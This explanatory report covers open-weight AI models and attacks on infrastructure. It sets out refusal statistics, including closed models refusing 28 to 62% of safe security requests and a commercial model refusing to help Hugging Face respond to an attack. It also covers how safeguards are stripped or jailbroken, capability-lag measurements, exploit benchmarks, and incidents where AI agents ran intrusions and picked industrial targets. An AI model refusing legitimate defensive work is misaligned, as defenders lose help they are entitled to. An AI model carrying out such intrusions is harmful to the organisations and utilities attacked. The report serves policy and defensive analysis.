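Closed models' refusals come largely from safeguards on the provider's servers. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 tasks built around software flaws. Each task asked the model, in three separate requests, to find and explain a flaw, to demonstrate it, and to turn it into a working attack. Of the seven closed models' 5,614 refusals, 99.5% came from the provider's filters or from an automatic switch to another model. The three open-weight models refused ten, five and none of the 1,290 requests each received.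 A hosting company's filter produced all ten of the first model's refusals, so someone running that model on their own computer would probably have met none.

The closed models might still have refused many of these requests without the filters. With GPT-6 Astra, 863 of 865 refusals were immediate, and Saebo and colleagues ended each request as soon as a filter was triggered. Their test therefore can't show how often the models would refuse such requests if someone published their weights.

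### Why refusals and recalls fail

Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights. People with access to the weights can often reverse this training easily, according to the UK AI Security Institute's analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Many users don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face offers thousands of modified models whose makers have deliberately removed the safeguards. Where no such copy exists, removing them can be inexpensive. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a capable model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026.

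The loss of refusals matters more as models improve. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues) compared the same models with and without their safeguards on tests of dangerous biochemical and hacking abilities. The difference grew with model size. Testing only the safeguarded version would therefore underestimate the danger most for the largest models.

Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it to their own purposes. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which this happened and standard tests often missed the change. A utility that trained an open-weight model on its own maintenance records could make its agents less cautious without knowing it.

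The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of general-purpose ways around the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can correct the versions that everyone uses, but an attacker with an open-weight model has no reason to install a corrected version.

Licences don't restore control over released weights. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence prohibited. A developer may also learn only after release that a model is more dangerous than expected, perhaps because users have connected it to better tools. By then, the developer cannot recall the copies.

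### How GLM-5.2 responded to dangerous requests

Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, in June 2026. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model that SaferAI tested for comparison, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

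The Next Web doesn't give the number of tasks or their wording, and the wording seems to make a large difference. In the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when the testers used publicly known tricks to get round its safeguards. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack and had no openly malicious purpose.

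GLM-5.2 has trained refusals, but they apparently depend more on the user's stated purpose than on the work requested. This is a hard problem for any developer, because a defender testing a system may need the same help as an attacker. CAISI tested the model with these refusals in place, so it treats its results as a lower bound on misuse.

If Claude was running behind its usual filters, as closed models normally do, SaferAI compared a whole service with a set of weights. This fairly compares what an attacker can obtain, but it gives little information about which company trained its model to be more cautious.

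Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai added more protection to GLM-5.3, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training necessarily stays with a downloaded copy. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a closed competitor, but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 make the finding easier to believe.

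### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Because users can remove a model's refusals, a developer deciding whether to publish its weights has to consider what the model could do without refusals. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous they could become in biology and hacking if a skilled adversary modified them for that purpose. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made such versions and compared them with other open and closed models.

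The modified versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" level of danger in the company's safety policy. OpenAI concluded that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, did not reach "High" in either field, even with the company's own advanced training tools. Few adversaries in 2025 could have made a stronger attempt. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Wallace as saying that the modified model was marginally better than other open-weight models at biology but "does not substantially push the frontier".

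METR (2025) reviewed the method from outside but did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. Özcan and colleagues object that comparing a model with those already available makes the standard "a moving target". If each new model were only 5% more capable than the best public one, every developer could call its own contribution small, yet capability would double after 15 releases. The objection applies less to OpenAI's other test, the fixed "High" level, although the company can revise that too.

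The study's conclusion applies to gpt-oss as it was in 2025, not to stronger models. According to Vonk, GLM-5.2 never took full control of a target program in one Anthropic test of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.3 did so in 4% of them. A developer that relied on the older model's score would have missed this change. The same model may also need retesting if better tools make it more useful to attackers.

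Published safety test results are rare, at least in China, which produces many of the leading open-weight models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis surveyed 857 models from nine Chinese companies. It found safety results for the specific model in only 31 cases, and only nine of those models had results published by launch. The companies may have tested more models privately, and some of the 857 were probably too weak to need much testing. Still, outsiders usually have no results to check before they can download a model.

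### Can developers build protection into the weights?

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep safeguards working after a model's weights are released. Tamper-resistant training is meant to produce safeguards that still work after someone modifies the model. Machine unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model while leaving the rest intact. Deep-Lock might encrypt the weights so that only someone with a key can modify the model.

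Researchers have criticised tamper resistance and unlearning for damaging useful abilities or for failing against determined attackers. It also remains unclear whether unlearning works at scale and whether further training could restore the removed knowledge. Özcan and colleagues call these methods promising but early, and think it is far too soon to dismiss them on these grounds. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by FAR.AI, also gives a fairly hopeful view of whether existing methods can meaningfully reduce the risks.

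Tamper resistance that only slows attackers is less useful for public weights than similar delays are for most kinds of security. A lock that takes a month to break reduces burglaries because every burglar has to break one. If removing a model's safeguards takes a month, one expert can do the work once and share the result with everyone. Tamper resistance could still delay misuse, but to prevent misuse altogether, it must hold against the most capable person who wants to break it and is willing to publish the result.

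In data filtering, the developer removes dangerous material from the training data before training, so the model never learns it. This should be harder to bypass than a refusal, because the model has no dangerous knowledge for a user to unlock. An adversary would have to teach the model the missing subject or give it the relevant documents.

Filtering is most promising where dangerous knowledge is specialised and separate from what ordinary users need, and hacking knowledge fits that description poorly. A programmer repairing a flaw has to understand what input triggers it and what the program then does, and an attacker starts from the same understanding. Each of Saebo and colleagues' tasks contains three requests that progress from explanation to attack. A developer that removed everything useful for the attack would probably also remove much of what makes a model good at finding and fixing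 errors.

Some hacking ability comes from choices that a developer could make differently. De Gregorio finds it unsurprising that models trained on the literature about offensive operations can carry them out. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Without that practice, the model might well have been a weaker attacker, but it would also have been less useful to defenders, and it would have kept its general programming skill.

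Users can also easily supply missing knowledge to a model that can read documents. Saebo and colleagues gave two open-weight models working demonstrations of known flaws before asking for attacks. On 24 tasks where the demonstration covered much of the attack but not all of it, one model's successes rose from 14 to 17 and the other's from 11 to 18. The experiment shows that models can use material they receive just before a task, though it did not test filtered models.

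For infrastructure, a developer might filter detailed material about industrial control equipment out of the training data, since it overlaps less with everyday programming. The benefit would probably be small, because engineers need the manuals for this equipment, many are public, and an intruder could give them to the model. Data filtering therefore seems useful for slowing down unskilled attackers, but a poor basis for deciding that a model with strong general hacking skills is safe to publish.

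### What users gain from open weights

A utility that runs a model locally can keep its records private, which is useful because they may reveal how its equipment works and where it is weak. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* mentions logs and vulnerability reports among the material that organisations cannot easily send outside. But the utility must then do its own monitoring, control who has access and test the model for weaknesses, which may be difficult for a small water company with few specialists.

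A supplier also can't withdraw a local copy. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after the US government restricted who could use it. A foreign operator that depended on the model would have had to find a replacement at short notice. AISI also notes that the supplier of a closed model can change it, which could disrupt a system that an operator has already tested.

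Open-weight models also tend to be cheaper, which helps attackers as much as other users. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, GLM-5.2 costs as little as a quarter of the price of closed models with similar abilities. AISI found a smaller saving on a set of security tasks that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6.

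Releasing the weights lets outside researchers run experiments that require them, which AISI says include some of its own safety research. They can also examine and stress-test a model without the developer's permission, and may find problems that the developer missed or preferred not to publish. Companies, schools and governments can adapt the model to local languages or unusual tasks.

Open weights can also help defenders directly. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a commercial model refused to help with the response, so Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Saebo and colleagues' results suggest this kind of refusal is common. Five of the seven closed models they tested refused every request the researchers classed as risky, but also refused 28 to 62% of the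 safe ones.

Developers of closed models could reduce this problem by giving verified defenders less restricted versions. A company would need to arrange that access before an attack, whereas it can download an open-weight model at any time.

### Staged release and the middle position

A developer can compromise by giving security partners access to a model before releasing its weights. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and it gave selected security partners access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay before.

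*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary limits with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. Two weeks may be enough to fix an online service but is too short for a plant that installs updates only during planned outages. The delay also does not prevent misuse after the weights are released.

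A capability threshold would instead base the release decision on what the model can do. For example, if tests showed that it could reliably build attacks on important software, the developer would withhold the weights or add conditions. De Gregorio wants controls to focus on specific dangerous abilities rather than whole models. He suggests publishing the core weights while restricting the parts most useful for attacks, but admits that this is technically challenging. Restricting hacking abilities this way may be especially hard, for the same reason that filtering them is.

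The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank where Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel work, proposes combining thresholds with several levels of access. Most models would stay open. Verified researchers could download a more dangerous model if it offered clear scientific benefits, much as they can apply for sensitive medical data. Others could use such a model in a controlled environment without getting the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous to open at any level. The think tank also wants infrastructure operators to strengthen their security, because it expects some misuse whatever developers do.

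Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", The Next Web reports. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that fast. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replies that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. Papadatos considers this overstated.

*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) summarises an argument by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that the case for banning open models is weaker because, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster. But a month is short, and an attack with a downloaded model is hard to trace to that model, so the lack of known attacks is weak evidence that there were none.

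Many benefits of openness don't require the most dangerous models, which supports the think tank's position. A utility that wants to summarise its maintenance logs privately can use an open model with only modest hacking ability. Local defence is harder to reconcile with that position, because a company fighting off a capable attacker may need a similarly capable model and may not have time to apply for access.

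The proposal would also need most leading developers to take part, and legal rules on release are still incomplete. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without comparable safety evaluations. If one developer restricts a model and another soon publishes a similar one, the restriction delays access by only weeks or months. A single approved researcher could also make the restriction ineffective by leaking the weights.

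## How capable are downloadable models of attacking infrastructure?

By autumn 2026, the best open-weight models could turn some software flaws into working attacks without human help, and one had taken over a small, poorly defended company network in a simulation. The best closed models had reached about the same level four to seven months earlier. The evidence about power and water systems is weaker, because most of it comes from closed models or from attack plans that nobody carried out.

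### The lag behind closed models

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of the capability lag in hacking, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks that test particular skills, such as finding a flaw or working out what an unfamiliar program does. The easiest 18 tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest eight require ten or more years of experience.

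GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. Those closed models were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also a Chinese open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months in unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

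AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a cyber range, which is a simulated network for testing how far a model can carry an attack. It represents a company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models even when it was new.

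These results give an overall estimate of 4 to 7 months. AISI treats the longer figure as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges to test on. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long task.

A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These prices are for processing the same amount of text and don't account for how far each model got. An attacker could buy about 70 runs of V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run, but would gain little if all 70 stalled at the same step.

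Lee and Barry (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, gave a second estimate in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI combines the results of many hacking tests into one index. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on this index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and the best closed models had since reached 171.

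Much of the reason the gap seems to widen again after July is that the two groups count differently. AISI counts from the release of the closed model to the release of the open-weight one. Epoch counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already about two months old. By AISI's method, GLM-5.3 was only four to five months behind when it came out in August.

The lag as Epoch measures it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows this for general ability rather than hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind the closed models when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3.

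The two groups also measure different things. AISI uses its own tasks and long simulated attacks, whereas Epoch's index draws on about fifteen tests, most of them about building exploits (Ho, 2026, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*). An exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the index's scores come from only a few tests.

### Why one number can mislead

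Tests of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, show that the lag varies greatly from one skill to another. Moonshot released the model in July 2026, and the British and American institutes tested it before the weights were public, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reports that K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, after the testers had given it access to the network. Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete them all, in April, so the lag on this task was less than four months.

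K3 was much further behind at building exploits. The Decoder reports that neither K3 nor GLM-5.2 produced a full exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the leading US models produced 20. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an overall score of 32.2% for K3, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models.

GLM-5.3 closed some of that gap a month later. Fasano and colleagues found that it could build complete exploits by itself, which Mythos Preview had first done in the spring. They also cite CAISI's ranking of GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking. However, Vonk reports a 4% success rate, so its ability was still unreliable.

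How far GLM-5.3 appears to lag behind closed models depends on the test. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported by Axios, it scored 84.5% at finding known flaws, beating the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both at developing exploits.

Low success rates are also less reassuring when an attacker can easily repeat the attempt. If K3 has a 10% chance of completing the range each time, and each attempt is independent, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 90% chance in 22. But the 10% estimate rests on one success in ten attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 45%. On a real network, failed attempts might also alert the defenders before any attempt succeeded.

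### Attacking flaws before users have the fix

A security fix can show an attacker where the flaw is. Firefox's developers work in public, so anyone can read a fix before the update containing it reaches users. The time between a fix's publication and its installation is called the patch gap.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 tried to exploit Firefox flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working exploits for all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each exploit could steal a file from a user's computer if the user only opened a web page. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

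Each successful attack took about $1,000 worth of computing. The whole Firefox project, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, cost more than $100,000, or about $17,000 for each version. A real attacker would probably pay between $1,000 and $17,000, because they would have to repeat some of the preparation. An organised criminal group could afford even the higher amount.

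The researchers spent a similar amount trying to attack Google's Chrome browser and never succeeded, although they don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also depended on a separate, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it on October 27. The fix should make similar attacks harder. The researchers make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

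A closed model could do comparable work by June. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes. This result isn't directly comparable to GLM-5.3's six out of six, because Anthropic counted every fix separately, whereas GLM-5.3 could choose among the published fixes for each version. An attacker who succeeds with 8 fixes in 18 and has three to choose from has about an 83% chance that at least one works, assuming the three are independent.

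The Firefox result matters for infrastructure mainly because utilities' office staff use browsers. A stolen file could help an intruder get further into the company's network, but the intruder would need to do much more to control a pump. Unlike Firefox's developers, makers of industrial software often keep their code private, so outsiders can't simply read the fix. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could also build exploits from updates to Windows, whose code is private. Ament and colleagues had not tried this with open-weight models, though they expect the threat to grow as the models improve.

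### Tests on industrial systems

AISI has a separate range, Cooling Tower, that simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI tested Mythos Preview on its ranges in April, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement in multi-step attacks. But the model failed on Cooling Tower. According to The Decoder, it stalled in the simulated office network and never reached the industrial part, so the test did not measure how well it could handle the control equipment.

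A newer version of Mythos completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts in May. No model had done so before, according to gentic.news, which attributes the figures to AISI. Tech Jack Solutions gives the same numbers in *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* but says it could not open AISI's page to confirm them. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the result shows that a model can complete the attack but reveals little about how often it would succeed.

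Mythos is a closed model. In its July study, AISI gave no Cooling Tower score for GLM-5.2 and said only that results on its other ranges were broadly consistent with those on The Last Ones. If the lag of 4 to 7 months applies here too, an open-weight model would become able to complete Cooling Tower between September and December 2026. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from one closed model's result and there are wide differences between skills.

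The security company Frenos has tested whether open-weight models can plan attacks on industrial targets, without having them carry the attacks out. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that Frenos gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps needed to reach a specific objective. The tests included 2,520 attempts to write a complete attack plan.

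| Models | Successful plans |
|---|---|
| Best three | About 90% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Three others that Frenos considered leading models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Given the number of attempts, differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. More surprisingly, a downloadable model did better than three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier, so high general capability evidently does not guarantee skill at this kind of planning. The weakness of American open-weight models also does not protect US utilities, because an attacker can download a foreign one.

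Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the test or work out a lag in months. Frenos also sells security, so it benefits when operators are worried. A plan that looks complete may fail at the first step on real equipment. The test is decent evidence that some models can supply knowledge an unskilled intruder lacks, as the downloaded model did in the example of the town's water company. It gives little indication of how often such an intruder would succeed.

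### What simulations leave out

AISI tested GLM-5.2 on ranges that had no active defenders and lacked the defensive tools of a well-protected network, and it did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The model started with access to the network, which a real intruder has to obtain first, and the network contained flaws for it to find. AISI's conclusion about K3, as quoted by The Decoder, is accordingly limited to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems".

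Causing physical damage also requires some understanding of the industrial process. An intruder who reaches a controller may not know how the tanks, the independent safety devices and the staff will respond to a change. A simulation can include some of this, but every plant is different, and operators know theirs far better than outsiders do. But an intruder who only wants to cause disruption may not need much understanding, because even a failed attack can make industrial equipment malfunction.

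AISI has since removed some of the simplifications. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security controls and no attack route planted by its designers. With their safeguards off, OpenAI's two Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Despite its name, the range represents a corporate network, not a power plant. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error had given the model a head start.

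Both models are closed, but the result suggests what downloadable models may do next. GPT-6 Astra was in use by October 2026. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would match it in the first half of 2027. AISI cautioned in July that the lag it had measured did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the big jumps that closed ones made in April. GLM-5.3 has since repeated part of those jumps, which makes AISI's caution somewhat less reassuring. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

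Several things could also make open-weight models more dangerous in practice than they look in tests. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from them and thinks it slightly underestimated their abilities. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that his company had used a fairly simple setup and that better tools, with more context and feedback, could have raised the scores. The range tests also measure a model working alone, but a skilled attacker could help it past the step where it gets stuck.

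Hardware requirements give defenders some extra time. The leading open-weight models are too large for an ordinary home computer, so most users have to rent machines or go through a hosting company. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best AI within a year. That finding is about general ability, but if it roughly holds for hacking, an intruder using only a home computer is several months behind one who can pay for servers.

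### How long a slow repair leaves a plant exposed

The lag gives defenders time to act on what closed models find. Suppose a closed model becomes able to find a flaw in a plant's control software, and the operator starts a repair that takes P months. An open-weight model becomes able to find the same flaw L months after the closed one did. If P is greater than L, the plant is exposed for the difference:

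exposure = P − L

A nine-month repair and a six-month lag leave three months in which an attacker could find the flaw with a downloaded model. If the repair takes less time than the lag, the exposure is zero. The results for a few other cases, in months, are:

| Repair time | Lag of 4 | Lag of 6 | Lag of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 18 | 14 | 12 | 8 |

The nine-month row shows why AISI's finding matters to slow industries. At the longest lag AISI measured in 2025, an operator that needs nine months for the repair would have finished a month early. At the shortest lag it measured in 2026, the plant is exposed for five months. The change barely affects an office that installs updates within weeks, but a plant that needs a year and a half is exposed for at least eight months at any of these lags. Finishing the repair a month sooner helps as much as a lag one month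 longer, and the operator has some influence over how long the repair takes.

The formula assumes that the operator learns of the flaw at once. If two months pass before work begins, the three months of exposure become five. It also assumes that attackers depend on open-weight models, but some are skilled enough without them and others misuse closed models. Both assumptions can make the formula understate exposure. It can also overstate exposure, because it counts a plant as exposed from the first day a model could find the flaw, and an attacker may look for it much later or never.

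The Firefox study points to a worse case. Once a fix is public, an attacker needs only a model that can work backwards from it, not one that can find the flaw unaided. If a downloadable model can already do that, L is zero, and a plant that waits nine months for its next planned outage to install the fix is exposed the whole time. Most cyberattacks target known flaws that companies have not yet patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Epoch's researchers tested browsers, so it is uncertain how soon this will apply to control software. Until the plant installs the fix, its safety depends on whether an attacker can reach the flawed device.

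## What have attackers done to infrastructure with AI so far?

By late November 2026, attackers had used AI to steal government records, find a water company's industrial systems and write software aimed at industrial controllers. No public case shows that AI damaged equipment or cut off anyone's power or water. The largest loss was financial, and the victim's own AI is the only AI known to have played a part in it.

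| Case | AI's part | Model | OT reached? | Known harm | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Did most of the work | Closed | Not reported | A few organisations breached | Chinese state group, according to Anthropic |
| Monterrey water utility, December 2025 to February 2026 | Wrote software, picked out industrial systems | Closed | No | Office network breached | Unknown |
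| Servers in China, May 2026 | Chose targets, tried to break in | Open-weight, on its developer's service | Not reported | None from the AI; data stolen in separate manual attacks | A hacker in Zhuhai, China, according to Unit 42 |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | Ran much of the campaign | Not named | Not reported | 85 accounts breached, 2,500 personnel records stolen | China suspected, not confirmed |
| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Wrote attack software | Not named | Apparently | None reported | None given |
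| Binance, October 2026 | The victim's own AI tool helped the attackers | Not named | Not applicable | $6.3 billion stolen | North Korean group, according to the FBI |

### Monterrey's water utility

In late February 2026, Gambit Security recovered a large collection of files from a series of break-ins at Mexican government organisations. One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine that case. Dragos' analysis, *AI in the Breach*, is based on more than 350 of the recovered items, most of them attack programs written by AI.

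The attacker used closed models from two companies. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and improved the software for it, while OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen information. After the attacker got into the utility's office network in January, Claude surveyed it and identified a system that connected the office to the plant. Claude rated this system a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. It then tried to get into the system and failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker breached the utility's operational technology.

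The company sells products for monitoring industrial networks, so it benefits when utilities worry about the security of those networks, but its conclusions are fairly restrained. It says Claude used well-known methods and added no new ability to attack industrial equipment, but it estimates that Claude did in hours the programming that would once have taken days or weeks. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* quotes a security executive, Rahul Powar, who thinks AI lowers the barrier for attackers "almost to zero". This case doesn't support a claim that strong, because ordinary protections kept the attacker out of the plant.

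Other investigators have confirmed much of the wider campaign. Trend Micro, a security company already tracking the same group, counted six Mexican government bodies that the group compromised with an AI agent's help in about nine days. Gambit counted nine bodies over the whole campaign. None of the three companies has identified the attacker.

Claude had played a similar part in the espionage that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, lists banks and chemical manufacturers among the roughly 30 targets. The hackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI agents did 80 to 90% of the work. Because the requests went through its own servers, Anthropic is well placed to know, but outsiders cannot easily check the figure.

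### The campaign in Taiwan

Over four days in July 2026, hackers used a group of up to eight AI agents to attack Taiwan's government. Liu reports for CNN in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* that the agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 user accounts and took 2,500 personnel records. The figures come from Dream, an Israeli company that discovered the operation from nearly 1,400 files in an online archive.

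It is less clear what happened to the energy companies. CBINEWS reports that the attackers broke into at least seven of them, but CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* quotes Dream as saying the agents were "scanning" these companies and a nuclear safety agency for weaknesses. Attackers may scan a system before breaking in, but a scan alone doesn't show that they got in. No account mentions any effect on power supplies.

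Accounts also differ on how much the agents did alone. Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, told CNN that this was believed to be the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. Taiwan's digital ministry described a mixture of conventional hacking and AI agents, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*. Dream called the attack "near-autonomous" and said that building such a system takes careful tuning, which is in some tension with its conclusion that the cost of a competent attack has collapsed. Skilled people had prepared the agents, which may well have then carried out most of the steps.

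The ministry confirmed that the attack came from overseas and said the affected bodies had "handled" it (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*). Internal documents in simplified Chinese led outside experts to suspect hackers from China. Neither Taiwan nor Dream has confirmed this, and language is weak evidence by itself because an attacker can imitate it.

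### An open-source framework is not an open-weight model

CyberScoop says that the hackers in Taiwan used open-source AI models, but it names only two open-source agent frameworks. A framework is the software that gives a model its tools and divides work among agents. Users can connect one to an open-weight model on their own computer or to a closed model through its developer's service, so the use of an open-source framework doesn't show whether the model's weights were public.

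No published account names the model that the agents in Taiwan used. Dream found that the hackers had bypassed the model's safeguards, but it could have been either open-weight or closed, since open-weight models are usually trained to refuse harmful requests too.

One of the same frameworks was used in another case, where the model is known. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a hacker in Zhuhai, China, who connected the framework to DeepSeek, a Chinese model. In a session on May 7, 2026, the hacker gave the agent an initial task, and it apparently did the rest. It looked for vulnerable servers, gave up on one kind of software, researched others and tried again. Unit 42 thinks the agent did hundreds of hours' worth of target selection in minutes.

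Every break-in the agent attempted failed because the servers it found lacked the settings the attacks needed. Working by hand, the hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 considers the agent's failure a narrow one and expects such attacks to succeed against less careful targets. That is reasonable, but the agent also mistakenly put the hacker's files on the open internet, where the researchers found them.

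Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* places DeepSeek among the leading Chinese developers of open-weight models, but this hacker used the company's own online service. DeepSeek could in principle have noticed the misuse and closed the account, as OpenAI did with an account that it believes belonged to the same campaign. The case therefore doesn't involve the loss of control that makes open-weight models a distinct problem.

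### Siemens controllers and the American water systems

NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), published on August 19, is the clearest official warning about AI and industrial equipment. It reports that attackers were using AI to write software for attacking these widely used controllers. The attackers were looking for poorly protected devices in the United States, mostly in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. The agencies think they probably wanted to study these sites and prepare to disrupt them later.

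Unlike the attacker in Monterrey, these attackers apparently reached OT. According to the advisory, they were gaining access to exposed controllers and reading and changing data on them. But some of this activity may have been practice on the attackers' own equipment. The advisory doesn't report any damage or identify the attackers, the AI model, or any victim.

The agencies say that AI "dramatically" reduces the skill and time such work requires, but they give no measurements. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) quotes Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, who agrees: "The barrier that used to be expertise is now time." But in his own company's tests, most models failed to plan most attacks, which suggests that expertise still matters.

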